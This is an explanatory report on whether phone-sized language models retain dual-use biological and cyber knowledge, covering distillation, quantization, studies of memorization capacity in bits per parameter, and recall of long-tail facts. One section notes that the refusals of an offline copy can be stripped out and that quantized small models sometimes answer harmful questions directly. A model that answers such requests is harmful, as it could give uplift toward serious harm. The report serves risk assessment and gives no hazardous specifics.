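# Survival of dual-use biological and cyber knowledge in phone-sized language models

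## Phone-sized models and dual-use knowledge

A phone-sized model is a language model of roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters, small enough to run in a phone's memory without a server, whereas the largest models need data centres. Apple and Google build such models into phones for jobs like summarizing notifications or pulling a date out of a flyer. Models of up to 10 billion parameters are a useful comparison because they share most of their design with phone-sized models.

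Dual-use knowledge is technical knowledge with legitimate uses that could also help someone cause serious harm. Much of biology and cybersecurity is dual-use, because protecting people from a disease or a cyberattack requires understanding how it works. Large language models learn a good deal of this knowledge from their training text. A model a hundredth of the size can't hold all of it, and it isn't obvious in advance which parts will be missing.

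### Parameters, tokens and pretraining

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens for Gemma 4, Google's current family of openly downloadable models. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that the model multiplies and adds to turn the text into probabilities for the next token. In pretraining, the developer starts with random values for the weights, runs the model over an enormous body of text and, at each token, adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that came next in the text gets a slightly higher probability.

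Language models pick up facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. A model can better predict what follows "The capital of Australia is" if its weights link Australia to Canberra, so training pushes them that way. Facts that a model can state from its weights alone, without documents or search, are called parametric knowledge. No single weight holds the fact about Canberra, and there is no list of facts for a developer to read, so people find out what a model knows by asking it questions.

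Long-tail facts appear in very few of the documents a model was trained on, unlike Canberra, which appears in a vast number. Training therefore has few chances to adjust the weights to encode them. Much specialist knowledge consists of such facts.

After pretraining, developers train the model further on example conversations and human ratings of answers. This shapes how the model responds to users, including its refusal of some requests. Developers can also return to next-token training on text from one field, such as law or medicine, which is called continued pretraining.

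### Distillation

Most developers of small models supplement raw text with distillation, in which they train a small model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes distillation as an efficient way of moving knowledge and capabilities into smaller models "with minimal performance loss". Minimal performance loss doesn't necessarily mean that the student retains rare facts, since it could easily do well on common tasks without them.

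The simplest version uses text that the teacher wrote. Logit distillation goes further: the student matches the teacher's full probability distribution over the next token. The difference shows in the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. In ordinary pretraining the loss at each position is

−log p_student(the token that came next),

so only one token in the vocabulary counts as right. In logit distillation it becomes

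−Σ p_teacher(v) · log p_student(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

Suppose the teacher gives Canberra a probability of 90%, Sydney 6% and Melbourne 1% (these numbers are invented). A student trained on ordinary text would learn only that the answer was Canberra. With the teacher's distribution, it also learns that Sydney is a plausible mistake and "banana" is not, so each token of training text carries more information.

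*Short Data, Long Context* (Huber, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that distillation can improve a student's retrieval from long inputs even when the training documents are short. The team, at Meta, trained a student of 1.1 billion parameters against Llama-4 Scout, a teacher of 109 billion. In the second phase of training, they packed many short documents into windows of 128,000 tokens and blocked the student from looking across from one document to the next. Half the documents ran to 466 words or fewer, and the training data contained no books or long articles. The student still became better at retrieving items from very long inputs than a twin that saw the same text without a teacher. The paper attributes this to slight shifts in the teacher's probabilities that depend on a token's position, which give the student information about long distances that the text itself doesn't supply.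 Unlike this ability, which affects the teacher's probabilities at every position in the training text, a fact about one obscure enzyme affects them only where the text comes near the subject.

The teacher model does not have to be very large. Apple (2025) trained its on-device model with a distillation loss, and built the teacher by expanding a model of about 3 billion parameters into a mixture of experts, a design with many parallel blocks that runs only a few at a time. Apple's next generation may have had larger teachers. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* describes it as distilled from unspecified models in Gemini, Google's flagship line, while Apple says only that its models were "custom-built in collaboration with Google".

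### Quantization and the memory arithmetic

Developers usually train models with 16 bits per weight. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, such as 4. Four bits can represent 16 values and two bits only four, so the developer rounds every weight to the nearest permitted value. If the permitted two-bit values are −1, −⅓, ⅓ and 1, a weight of 0.41 becomes ⅓. In practice, a group of weights also shares a scaling factor, which stretches or shrinks the permitted values to suit that group.

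A developer can round a model's weights after training and accept the loss in quality, or simulate the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. The second method is called quantization-aware training. Google offers versions of Gemma 4 made this way, and Apple used the same method for its on-device model.

The memory a model's weights need, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per weight, divided by eight. Three billion parameters take 6 GB at 16 bits, 1.5 GB at 4 bits, and 0.75 GB at 2 bits.

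| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 GB | 1 GB | 0.5 GB | 0.25 GB |
| 3 billion | 6 GB | 3 GB | 1.5 GB | 0.75 GB |
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB | 1 GB |
| 10 billion | 20 GB | 10 GB | 5 GB | 2.5 GB |

These figures cover only the weights. A running model also keeps a cache of intermediate results, which grows with the length of the text it is processing. *Consumer Inference Systems*, by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, includes two phones, an iPhone 17 Pro and a Galaxy S26 Ultra. Each has 12 GB of memory, which the model must share with the operating system and other open apps. The firm counts a model as small if its quantized weights and a cache for about 8,000 tokens fit in 8 GB. According to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), flagship phones of 2026 support smaller models than that,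 up to roughly 4 billion parameters at 4 bits, or about 2 GB of weights.

### What phones run in 2026

Apple's 2025 on-device model has about 3 billion parameters. Apple says it uses 2 bits per weight for the main body of the model and 4 bits for the embedding table, which turns tokens into the numbers the model works with. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* disputes reports of a "uniform 2-bit" scheme, and Apple's figures aren't uniform either, though they put most weights at 2 bits. The 2026 successor, AFM 3 Core, also has about 3 billion parameters, but Apple has not announced its bit width.

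Google's counterparts are Gemma 4 E2B and E4B. *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) presents them as the basis of Gemini Nano 4, the model that Android itself supplies to apps. The mobile versions mix 2-bit and 4-bit weights. Few people have Gemini Nano 4 so far. In *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?*, Keverenge (2026) counted seven supported phones in late August. The Gemma models are much more widely available because anyone can download them.

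The "E" in those names stands for "effective". E2B has 2.3 billion effective parameters but 5.1 billion in total, and E4B has 4.5 billion and 8 billion, according to *Gemma 4* (2026), a set of notes on Google's model card. Most of the difference lies in large lookup tables that give every layer its own small entry for each token. Memory use depends on the total. Google lists 11.4 GB for E2B at 16 bits, which matches 5.1 billion parameters at two bytes each plus Google's 20% allowance for overhead, counted in binary gigabytes (2³⁰ bytes). The mobile version needs only 1.1 GB, which is too little for 5.1 billion parameters even at 2 bits each, so presumably some of the tables stay in the phone's storage.

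Apple has taken that idea much further. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters stored in flash, and the phone loads between 1 and 4 billion of them into memory, depending on the request. PrismML, a company that specializes in extreme compression, shrinks the model instead. Its *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model compressed from 54 GB to 3.9 GB, at about 1.1 bits per weight, so that it fits on an iPhone 17 Pro. This is the company's claim about its own product, though the arithmetic is sound.

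"Phone-sized" describes a class of model more than a fixed hardware limit, and the size of model that phones can run is rising. The total number of parameters probably indicates a model's factual knowledge better than the number active at one moment, because a fact can be stored in weights that the phone loads only when a question requires them. Researchers measure this storage in bits per parameter, which is the amount of factual information a model stores divided by its number of parameters.

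### Kinds of dual-use knowledge

Biological knowledge ranges from school lessons to the habits of a single laboratory, and a small model won't lose all of it at the same rate. It helps to sort this knowledge by how people write it down.

The top layer is textbook concepts, such as how a vaccine prepares the immune system or why encryption needs a key. Thousands of documents explain these concepts in slightly different words, so they should be among the last things a small model loses. Specialist detail is narrower, such as the best growing temperature for one strain of baker's yeast or the default settings in one release of a mail server. Such a detail may appear in only a few papers or manuals, which makes it a long-tail fact in the sense above.

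Hands-on troubleshooting is harder to classify because it draws on both memory and method. When a yeast culture fails to grow or a backup script stops halfway through, an experienced person relies partly on memory of similar failures, much of which is never published. They also follow a method of listing the likely causes, testing the easiest ones first, and changing one thing at a time. A model could be good at the method even if it contains very little information about past failures.

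Tests measure some of these layers better than others. The best-known one, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), consists of 3,668 four-choice questions on knowledge adjacent to biological, chemical and cyber hazards. It measures recognition, or picking the right answer from a list. Free recall, which is producing the answer with no options shown, is harder for the model and closer to what a person would want from it.

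### Knowledge and skill

The method in that example is a procedural skill, which is the ability to carry out a kind of task, such as planning, debugging or multi-step inference, rather than knowledge of a particular fact. Developers of phone-sized models already rely on this distinction. Apple recommends its 3-billion-parameter model for summarizing, extracting information and short dialogue, and says it is "not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge". App developers can connect it to outside sources for facts it lacks.

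A small model can beat a much larger one at a particular skill while trailing it on questions that require knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a recent model from the American company Liquid AI, has about 1.7 billion parameters and takes up about 1 GB at 4 bits. According to the company's own figures, reported in ASCII.jp's *スマホで動くローカルAIが進化、ツール操作で大型モデル超えも Liquid AI「LFM3」発表*, it scores 71.39 on a test of calling external software tools correctly, against 62.83 for Qwen3.5-9B, an Alibaba model more than five times its size. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it scores 63.37 against the larger model's 80.40. That gap may reflect weaker reasoning as well as missing knowledge, since the questions demand both. The small model also trails by 65.56 to 87.11 at finding information in long texts, so some skills evidently survive at small sizes better than others.

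Someone trying to misuse a capable model that lacks the relevant facts might supply them from documents. But a person who doesn't know the field may not know which documents to look for, or notice when the model has made something up to fill a gap. The Frontier Model Forum leans towards seeing skill as the greater concern. Its brief lists scientific reasoning, coding and general problem-solving among the abilities that malicious actors would most want to copy from a large model, and singles out general reasoning because it carries over to unfamiliar tasks. The brief reports no experiments, so this is informed opinion from companies that also have a commercial interest in preventing their models from being copied.

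### Why the weights matter more than the refusals

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. Those controls don't work on a downloaded copy that runs offline. Because people can copy and alter a model stored on a device, nobody can rely on its refusals. Even if nobody deliberately alters the model, it may refuse inconsistently. *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) warns that quantized small models sometimes answer harmful questions directly, though its observations come from two older models.

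It is therefore safer to judge a phone-sized model by what its weights contain. When a test marks refusals as wrong answers, its score mixes trained refusal with gaps in knowledge, and only the gaps would remain in an altered copy. Omissions are also more valuable than they would be on a server, because a fact that never entered the weights is missing from every copy until somebody supplies it.

The first question is whether a model with a few billion parameters retains specialist facts in biology and cybersecurity after distillation and quantization to 4 or 2 bits per weight. The second is whether those facts matter more for misuse than the reasoning skills that small models do acquire. The answer to the second depends on uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a task with a model than with the other resources they already have, such as a library, a search engine or a knowledgeable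 friend. A model can score well on a knowledge test and provide almost no uplift if a quick search would turn up the same facts.

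## How much factual knowledge fits in a few billion parameters

Researchers measure how much factual knowledge a model stores by training small models from scratch on made-up facts. Because they know exactly how much information went in, they can calculate how much of it the weights hold afterwards. Quizzing an ordinary model doesn't show the total, because nobody knows how many facts its training text contained.

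### Counting bits with invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of fictional people. Each person has a name, picked from 160 million possible ones, and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender. A program chose all of these at random, so a model can't infer a person's university from their name and can only get it right by storing it.

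Storage is measured in bits. It takes one bit to identify one of two equally likely options, and log₂ n bits to identify one of n. The experiment uses 300 universities, so recording a person's university takes 8.2 bits. A birth date, with 67,200 possibilities, takes 16 bits. All six attributes together take 47.6 bits per person.

The program wrote each biography from 50 sentence templates per attribute and shuffled the sentences, so the same wording almost never recurred in a model's training data. Each presentation of a person's facts counts as one exposure, and in the main experiments every person got 1,000 exposures. The models followed the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. The populations ranged from 10,000 to 10 million people.

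To find out how much a model had stored, Allen-Zhu and Li measured its loss on the names and attributes only, ignoring filler such as "was born on". The number of bits per parameter is

R = N · [log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P.

Here N is the number of people, N₀ the 160 million possible names, S₀ the number of possible attribute combinations (about 200 trillion) and P the number of parameters. The model's average loss on a name is p₁, and its total loss over the six attributes is p₂. Raising e to the power of the loss gives roughly the number of options remaining. Narrowing a university from 300 candidates to 10 counts as log₂(300/10), or 4.9 of the 8.2 bits. A model that predicts every attribute perfectly has a p₂ of zero and is counted as storing all 47.6 bits. Its loss on names can't reach zero, because nothing predicts which person comes next, so names add only a few bits each.

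The best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, across a wide range of depths and widths, and none stored more than 2.3. When the data held no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of it.

The models could also use most of this knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li trained them further on questions and answers about half the people, then asked about the other half. The models could answer about as much as they had memorized, except at the capacity limit, where accuracy fell by a factor of 1.2. These models had seen each biography in varied wording. Models that had seen only one wording could complete the original sentences but answered almost no questions.

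### Fewer exposures and worse text

Famous facts easily reach a thousand exposures during training. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that one pass through Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, might include the capital of the United States a million times. Specialist facts appear far less often. When Allen-Zhu and Li cut the exposures to 100, peak capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. LLaMA and Mistral, two widely used newer designs, matched GPT-2 at 1,000 exposures, but at 100 GPT-2 stored about 1.3 times as much as they did.

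Real training text also contains plenty of detail that no model needs. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training tokens with junk biographies, drawn from a separate population of 100 million people so that each person appeared less than once on average. The models learned almost nothing about these people, but with 100 exposures of each useful person, the junk still cut capacity for the useful facts 20-fold compared with 100 exposures and no junk. More repetition made up most of the difference. Against the same baseline, the loss was threefold at 300 exposures, 1.5-fold at 600 and 1.3-fold at 1,000.

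When the junk seven-eighths of the training text repeated facts about only 1,000 people, the model's capacity for useful facts didn't change. Junk does harm when it is full of one-off details, such as product serial numbers. Text from other specialties is also full of such details, so a manual of mail-server settings is presumably junk for a model learning about strains of yeast, and vice versa.

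Allen-Zhu and Li reduced this loss of stored knowledge simply by putting a special token at the start of every useful biography, much as a web address might mark every Wikipedia article. The loss at 100 exposures shrank from 20-fold to twofold, and at 300 exposures it disappeared. A developer can therefore change how much of a field a model retains without adding parameters or finding new documents.

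### Why other experiments give other numbers

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) report a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained GPT-style models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens. Each token was picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it holds 11 bits and each string holds 704. The model's total loss, converted to bits, is the space needed to encode the strings using the model. The team subtracted this from the true size of the dataset and counted the difference as memorized. As the dataset grew, the amount memorized rose and then levelled off at a ceiling proportional to the model's size.

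The estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from training models on random strings, which separates memorization from generalization. A model that can add may print a correct sum it never saw in training, but it can only reproduce a random string by memorizing it. Every token in the string counts towards the total, and the model only has to continue a sequence it has seen before. The estimate of 2 bits per parameter comes from experiments with biographies, where only names and attributes count and the model has to connect them across differently worded sentences. The 3.6 figure is therefore closer to the raw storage limit of the weights, while the 2 figure is a better guide to how many facts someone could get out of a model.

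In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained models of up to 50 million parameters on biographies and scored each model with both measures. Their version of the Morris measure compares how well a model compresses biographies from its training data with how well it compresses biographies of new people. For ordinary 16-bit models, it gave results 1.55 to 2.13 times higher than the Allen-Zhu and Li formula. Morris's 3.6 bits per parameter is 1.8 times Allen-Zhu and Li's 2, so the choice of measure could explain the whole gap. The extra bits concern individual people but fall outside the six attributes. *Linger and Lose* leaves open which score better reflects factual knowledge.

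Capacity per parameter also depends on the model and the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports an experiment in the style of Morris and colleagues, with random labels and a different family of transformers (the type of network behind nearly all language models). The measured capacity was only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

In October 2026, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues proposed a more ambitious revision in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, arguing that earlier teams trained too briefly and barely tuned their training settings. They gave tiny one-layer models up to 40,000 exposures to random facts in the form (Paris, capital of, France), searched automatically for the best settings, and looked for the narrowest model that could memorize every fact. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. At 49,920 facts, the model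 needed just 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table.

That figure is far above 2 bits per parameter only because it excludes the table, which had a row for every entity and relation and made up 99% of the parameters at that size. With the table included, the models trained on 1,560 facts or more stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, with signs of levelling off. Allen-Zhu and Li got almost the same result with a quite different method and far less training. Most of the facts must be in the table, because they amount to about 700,000 bits and the other 4,617 parameters, at 32 bits each, can hold at most 148,000.

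These experiments all used invented data, but Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, used a commercial table of real companies, with 10 million rows and columns such as founding date and legal representative. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could be given while still reproducing about 95% of them exactly. Capacity rose linearly with model size. It also rose with the number of passes over the data, from almost nothing below about 35 passes to a plateau at around 1,000.

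The team repeated the size experiment on Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion facts. They estimated that a model would need a trillion parameters, not counting the embedding table, to memorize all of it in 100 passes. That is about 67 parameters per fact.

### A worked example

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters can hold 6 billion bits of knowledge, or 750 MB. (The weights of such a model also take up 750 MB when quantized to 2 bits, but that is a coincidence: the experiments behind the capacity figure used 16-bit weights, and heavy quantization reduces it.)

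A specialist field of a million facts, at 50 bits each, would take 50 million bits, or 0.8% of the model's capacity. Fifty bits per fact is generous, since it would cover a whole invented biography. Li (2026) estimates in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that the founding year of an institution takes about 9 bits. The field's share of capacity falls to 0.5% if the model stores 3.6 bits per parameter and rises to 2% if it stores 0.8. The Wikidata estimate also gives about 2%, because a million facts at 67 parameters each take 67 million parameters. So capacity alone doesn't keep a specialist field out of a phone-sized model.

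This involves some extrapolation, because neither Allen-Zhu and Li nor Lu and colleagues measured capacity in models above 0.5 billion parameters, a sixth of the size of the model in the example. However, Lu and colleagues fitted their line to models with at most 38 million parameters outside the embedding table, and it correctly predicted the capacity of a model eight times larger.

A phone-sized model has room for the facts of almost any one field, but not nearly enough for those of every field. At 67 parameters per fact, 3 billion parameters would hold 45 million Wikidata facts, or 0.3% of the database. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain somewhat less than 14 billion bits, which would nearly fill a model of 7 billion parameters.

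Facts also share the weights with language and reasoning. Lu and colleagues trained models on company facts together with an unrelated task, either judging whether one sentence follows from another or judging whether a product review is positive. In both cases the models memorized fewer facts than when trained on facts alone. A general-purpose model will therefore store less than the full 6 billion bits of facts.

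The next table shows how much knowledge a model with 3 billion parameters could store at the capacities Allen-Zhu and Li measured under different training conditions. "Junk" means that seven-eighths of the training tokens came from the large junk population.

| Training text | Exposures per useful fact | Bits per parameter | Capacity for useful facts | Share taken by a million 50-bit facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
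| No junk | 1,000 | 2 | 6 billion bits | 0.8% |
| No junk | 100 | 1 | 3 billion bits | 1.7% |
| Junk | 1,000 | 0.77 | 2.3 billion bits | 2.2% |
| Junk | 300 | 0.33 | 1 billion bits | 5% |
| Junk | 100 | 0.05 | 150 million bits | 33% |
| Junk, useful text tagged | 100 | 0.5 | 1.5 billion bits | 3.3% |

In the worst of these cases, the model has room for only three fields of that size, even though it has the same number of parameters as in the best case. These numbers are rough, but the 40-fold difference between the top row and the fifth is far larger than any disagreement about bits per parameter.

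Allen-Zhu and Li also tested mixtures of experts that used 8.8% of their parameters for each token. Their capacity was only 1.3 times lower than that of ordinary models of the same total size at 1,000 exposures, and 1.5 times lower at 100. Li found the same tendency in finished models, where the total number of parameters predicted scores on obscure factual questions better than the number active at once. Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced could therefore store many more facts than the size of the part in memory would suggest. The contribution of Gemma 4's lookup tables is less clear. Basareh and colleagues prove that a table can store facts when every entity has its own token, but most real names consist of several tokens.

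Newer models don't seem to store more facts per parameter. Li compared 100 open models with known release dates and found no measurable improvement in factual scores over time after accounting for model size.

### Rare facts in a crowded training set

The worked example relies on experiments in which every fact appears equally often, usually hundreds of times. In real training data, some facts appear far more often than others, and most specialist facts are rare.

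Uneven repetition of facts in the training data may not matter much by itself. Basareh and colleagues repeated their experiment with a skewed dataset, in which the most common fact appeared thousands of times as often as the rarest. The model width needed grew in much the same way as before. But even the rarest fact was in every batch of training data, so a model could be trained on it up to 40,000 times. Evidently, a model can learn a fact that is rare relative to others, provided that the fact still appears many times in training.

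Specialist facts usually don't meet that condition. If a detail appears in five papers and the developer trains on each paper four times, the model gets 20 exposures to it. The models of Lu and colleagues memorized almost nothing with fewer than about 35 exposures. Their test was strict, since it required nearly all the facts to be exactly right, and their models started with no knowledge of language, so a real model may well pick up some facts sooner. Smaller models are probably at a further disadvantage, though, because Chang and colleagues (2024), whose work Li cites, found that 7-billion-parameter models acquired facts considerably more effectively than 1-billion-parameter models.

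The exposures can come from a language model's rewrites as well as from separate human authors. When Allen-Zhu and Li had a language model write 40 versions of each biography and trained on each version 25 times, capacity was nearly the same as with 1,000 fresh versions. A developer who has a large model rephrase a textbook many times is giving extra exposures only to the facts in that textbook.

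How well a model learns facts depends on their density in the training text as well as on how often it sees them. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes experiments that mixed invented biographies into a large collection of educational web pages, with models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one typical run, biographies of 320,000 people made up 10% of 32 billion tokens, enough for about 100 passes over them. At a 1% share, a run ten times as long would provide the same number of passes. But the training needed to reach a given accuracy grew exponentially, or even faster, with the inverse of the biographies' share, and at low shares longer training barely helped.

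This result is worse for rare facts than that of the junk experiment, in which 1,000 exposures recovered most of the lost capacity. The two results are compatible if one-eighth of the training tokens, the share that Allen-Zhu and Li gave their useful biographies, is large enough to avoid the problem. Most specialist fields make up a much smaller share of a general training set.

Real training sets also contain far more information than a small model can hold. Morris and colleagues describe a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store 3.6 gigabytes. Text compresses well, so the real gap is smaller than these figures suggest, but it is still enormous. In their experiments on ordinary web text, models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity, then stored less about each passage and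 more about patterns that many passages share, which favours textbook concepts over one-off details.

Real facts, unlike those in the biographies, also overlap, which ought to save space, but results are mixed. Lu and colleagues found that models could store closely related columns efficiently, such as a company's type and the code for that type. But learning a fact in both directions, from company to representative and from representative to company, took as much room as learning two unrelated facts. Basareh and colleagues got their models to save space on such two-way relations, but only after tuning many more training settings than usual. Developers can't repeat a full-scale training run dozens of times to find the best settings, so Lu and colleagues' result is probably more realistic.

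If a model lacks a field because its training data rarely covered it and other facts competed for space, the model still has the capacity to learn that field, and further training could supply the missing exposures. But the model would forget some of what it knew before. When Lu and colleagues trained a model only on who wrote which books, it memorized 76% of these facts. After they trained it on the longitudes of companies, it could no longer name any of the writers. They had switched abruptly from one kind of fact to the other, and they advise developers to spread each kind evenly through training.

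## Which facts small models keep and which they lose

When a language model can't hold everything in its training text, most of the facts it lacks are ones that few documents stated. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2022) showed that accuracy on a question closely followed the number of training documents that mentioned its subject. Larger models did better on rare facts, and within one model family accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size.

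Three studies from 2026 find much the same in newer models, using very different questions: obscure trivia, facts on which published sources disagree, and requests for academic references.

### Size and frequency together

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked models to list from memory ten academic references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, which has 8.6 million works in the scholarly database OpenAlex, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. An automated service checked each reference's title, authors, year, publisher and identifier against real records, and a language model judged whether the reference was relevant. Multiplying the scores from these two checks gave a quality score between 0 and 1.

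The main analysis covers 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Their scores fit the formula

quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ P + 0.46 · log₁₀ S − 5.19).

P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in training text. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0 and 1 and steep in between. The formula explains about 60% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.60). Model size alone explains 42%, and the number of works adds another 18 percentage points.

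For a model with 3 billion parameters, the formula predicts a score of 0.15 on a topic with a million works and 0.04 on a topic with a thousand. For a model with 405 billion parameters, it predicts 0.81 and 0.51. So the small model should score lower on the popular topic than the large model does on the obscure one. The measured averages are consistent with these predictions. Google's Gemma 3 4B, an older small model, averaged 0.08, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B averaged 0.64.

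In this formula, a tenfold increase in model size has the same effect as a 1,600-fold increase in S, the number of works on a topic. But S is only a loose guide to how often any one reference appears, because new papers mostly add new facts instead of repeating old ones, so the formula doesn't show that repetition matters little. Citation counts are a better guide, because every citation puts a paper's details into another document. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly were mainly famous ones, with a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for those recalled by the 405-billion-parameter version.

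### Signal and interference

Smith and colleagues explain the pattern by the way facts share space inside a model. A model represents each fact as a direction in a space with a limited number of dimensions. It encounters far more facts in training than it has dimensions, so the directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. When the model retrieves fact i, it therefore gets a mixture:

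r_i = ⟨v_i, v_i⟩ + Σ ⟨v_i, v_j⟩, summed over every other fact j.

Here v_i is the direction for fact i, and the angle brackets measure how much two directions overlap. The first term is the signal from the fact itself, and the sum is the interference from all the other facts.

Two random directions in a space of N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. A larger model has more dimensions, so facts interfere less with each other. The signal for a fact grows with the number of times the fact appeared in training, and the model can recall the fact if this signal is stronger than the interference.

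Suppose a textbook fact has a signal of 0.5 and a specialist detail has a signal of 0.05 (both numbers are invented). With 10,000 dimensions, the interference level is 0.01, well below both signals. With 100 dimensions, it rises to 0.1, and only the textbook fact's signal is still above it. Shrinking a model raises the interference for every fact, and it exceeds the signals of the rarest facts first.

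This mechanism is plausible, but Smith and colleagues don't claim to have proved it. Their data fit the curve it suggests, but other mechanisms could produce the same curve. The mechanism also simplifies the interference, which depends on how many facts compete at once and how strong they are.

When the models lacked a fact, they usually made one up. The service could fully verify 30% of the references from Llama 3.1 8B and couldn't verify 42% at all. The rest were partly verifiable, often real papers with a wrong year or co-author. The smaller Llama 3.2 1B also made up repetitive references. Eight of its nine political science references were the same 1971 book with different publication years.

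The study covers only academic references in English, and it can't show that frequency causes recall, because nobody varied the training text. One of its authors co-founded the checking service, but the other four tested it against human ratings and found 94% agreement, and it passed no invented reference as real. The formula leaves 40% of the variation unexplained. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 while Qwen3 8B, an Alibaba model of the same size, scored 0.05, so training choices evidently matter a lot too.

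### Seven tiers of obscurity

A list of references tests several details at once, while Li's short questions each have a single answer, such as a founding year. Li chose facts that a model can't work out by reasoning. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, and the final scores exclude 89 that turned out to be ambiguous or wrong.

Li sorted the questions into tiers using six models of increasing capability. Tier 1 holds the questions the smallest model could answer, tier 2 holds those only the second-smallest and above could answer, and so on up to tier 7, which holds the questions none of the six could answer. Li discarded the roughly 15% of questions that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong.

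The table shows how two phone-sized models and Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored on each tier.

| Tier | Weakest sorting model that could answer | Example | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Capital of Norway | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 88% | 79% | 100% |
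| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 31% | 26% | 100% |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 7% | 7% | 94% |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 2% | 6% | 83% |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| 7 | None | Country that contains Tadekho Hill | 0% | 13% | 6% |

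A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, Li fitted the line

score = 24.2% + 15.9% · log₁₀ P,

where P is again the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points, and the line explains 91% of the variation. For 3 billion parameters it gives 24.2 + 15.9 × 0.48, or about 32%. For 1 trillion it gives 24.2 + 15.9 × 3, or about 72%. The six models that Li lists at 3 or 4 billion parameters scored between 29% and 37%, so the line describes phone-sized models fairly well.

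These two figures overstate the small model's knowledge. Llama 3.2 3B earned 82% of its points on tiers 1 and 2, while Kimi K2.6 earned only 40% of its points there. On the other five tiers, Llama averages 8% and Kimi averages 60%.

Even some of that 8% may be luck. In tier 7, Gemma 3 4B scored 13% and Gemma 3 270M scored 12%, while Kimi K2.6 scored 6%. The Gemma models surely don't know more obscure facts than Kimi K2.6, which is thousands of times larger than Gemma 3 270M. But they attempted far more of the tier 7 questions than Kimi K2.6, which declined most of them, and some questions are guessable. Many of the harder ones ask for a computer scientist's research field and one piece of their work, and naming the field alone earns half a point.

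### How far to trust the tiers

Part of the stepped pattern in the table comes from how the questions were sorted. Li sorted them using models of different sizes, so larger models were bound to do better on the higher tiers. Discarding questions that broke the pattern also strengthened it. The straight-line trend across 93 models from 19 developers is stronger evidence, because only five of those models were used in the sorting.

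Li is also the only author, works at a company called Pine AI, and had an AI coding agent run the experiments and write the paper under spoken direction. An outside check by Sturb and LawrenceC, published on the forum LessWrong, found a discrepancy in an earlier version. That version deducted points for wrong answers, and according to the paper a tier's score could fall below zero, but the published scores stopped at zero. One of Li's aims was to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret, and the zero limit greatly changed those estimates. GPT-5.5 came out at 4.9 trillion parameters with the limit and 1.5 trillion without it.

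Li responded by removing the penalty and rescoring every model. The link between size and score doesn't depend much on the penalty as long as scores can't fall below zero. With that limit, a tenfold increase in size adds between 15.9 and 16.7 points under every penalty Li tried. Without it, heavy penalties make the line fit much worse, because models that guess a lot get very low scores. The sizes of phone-sized models are public anyway, so the problem of undisclosed sizes has little bearing on them.

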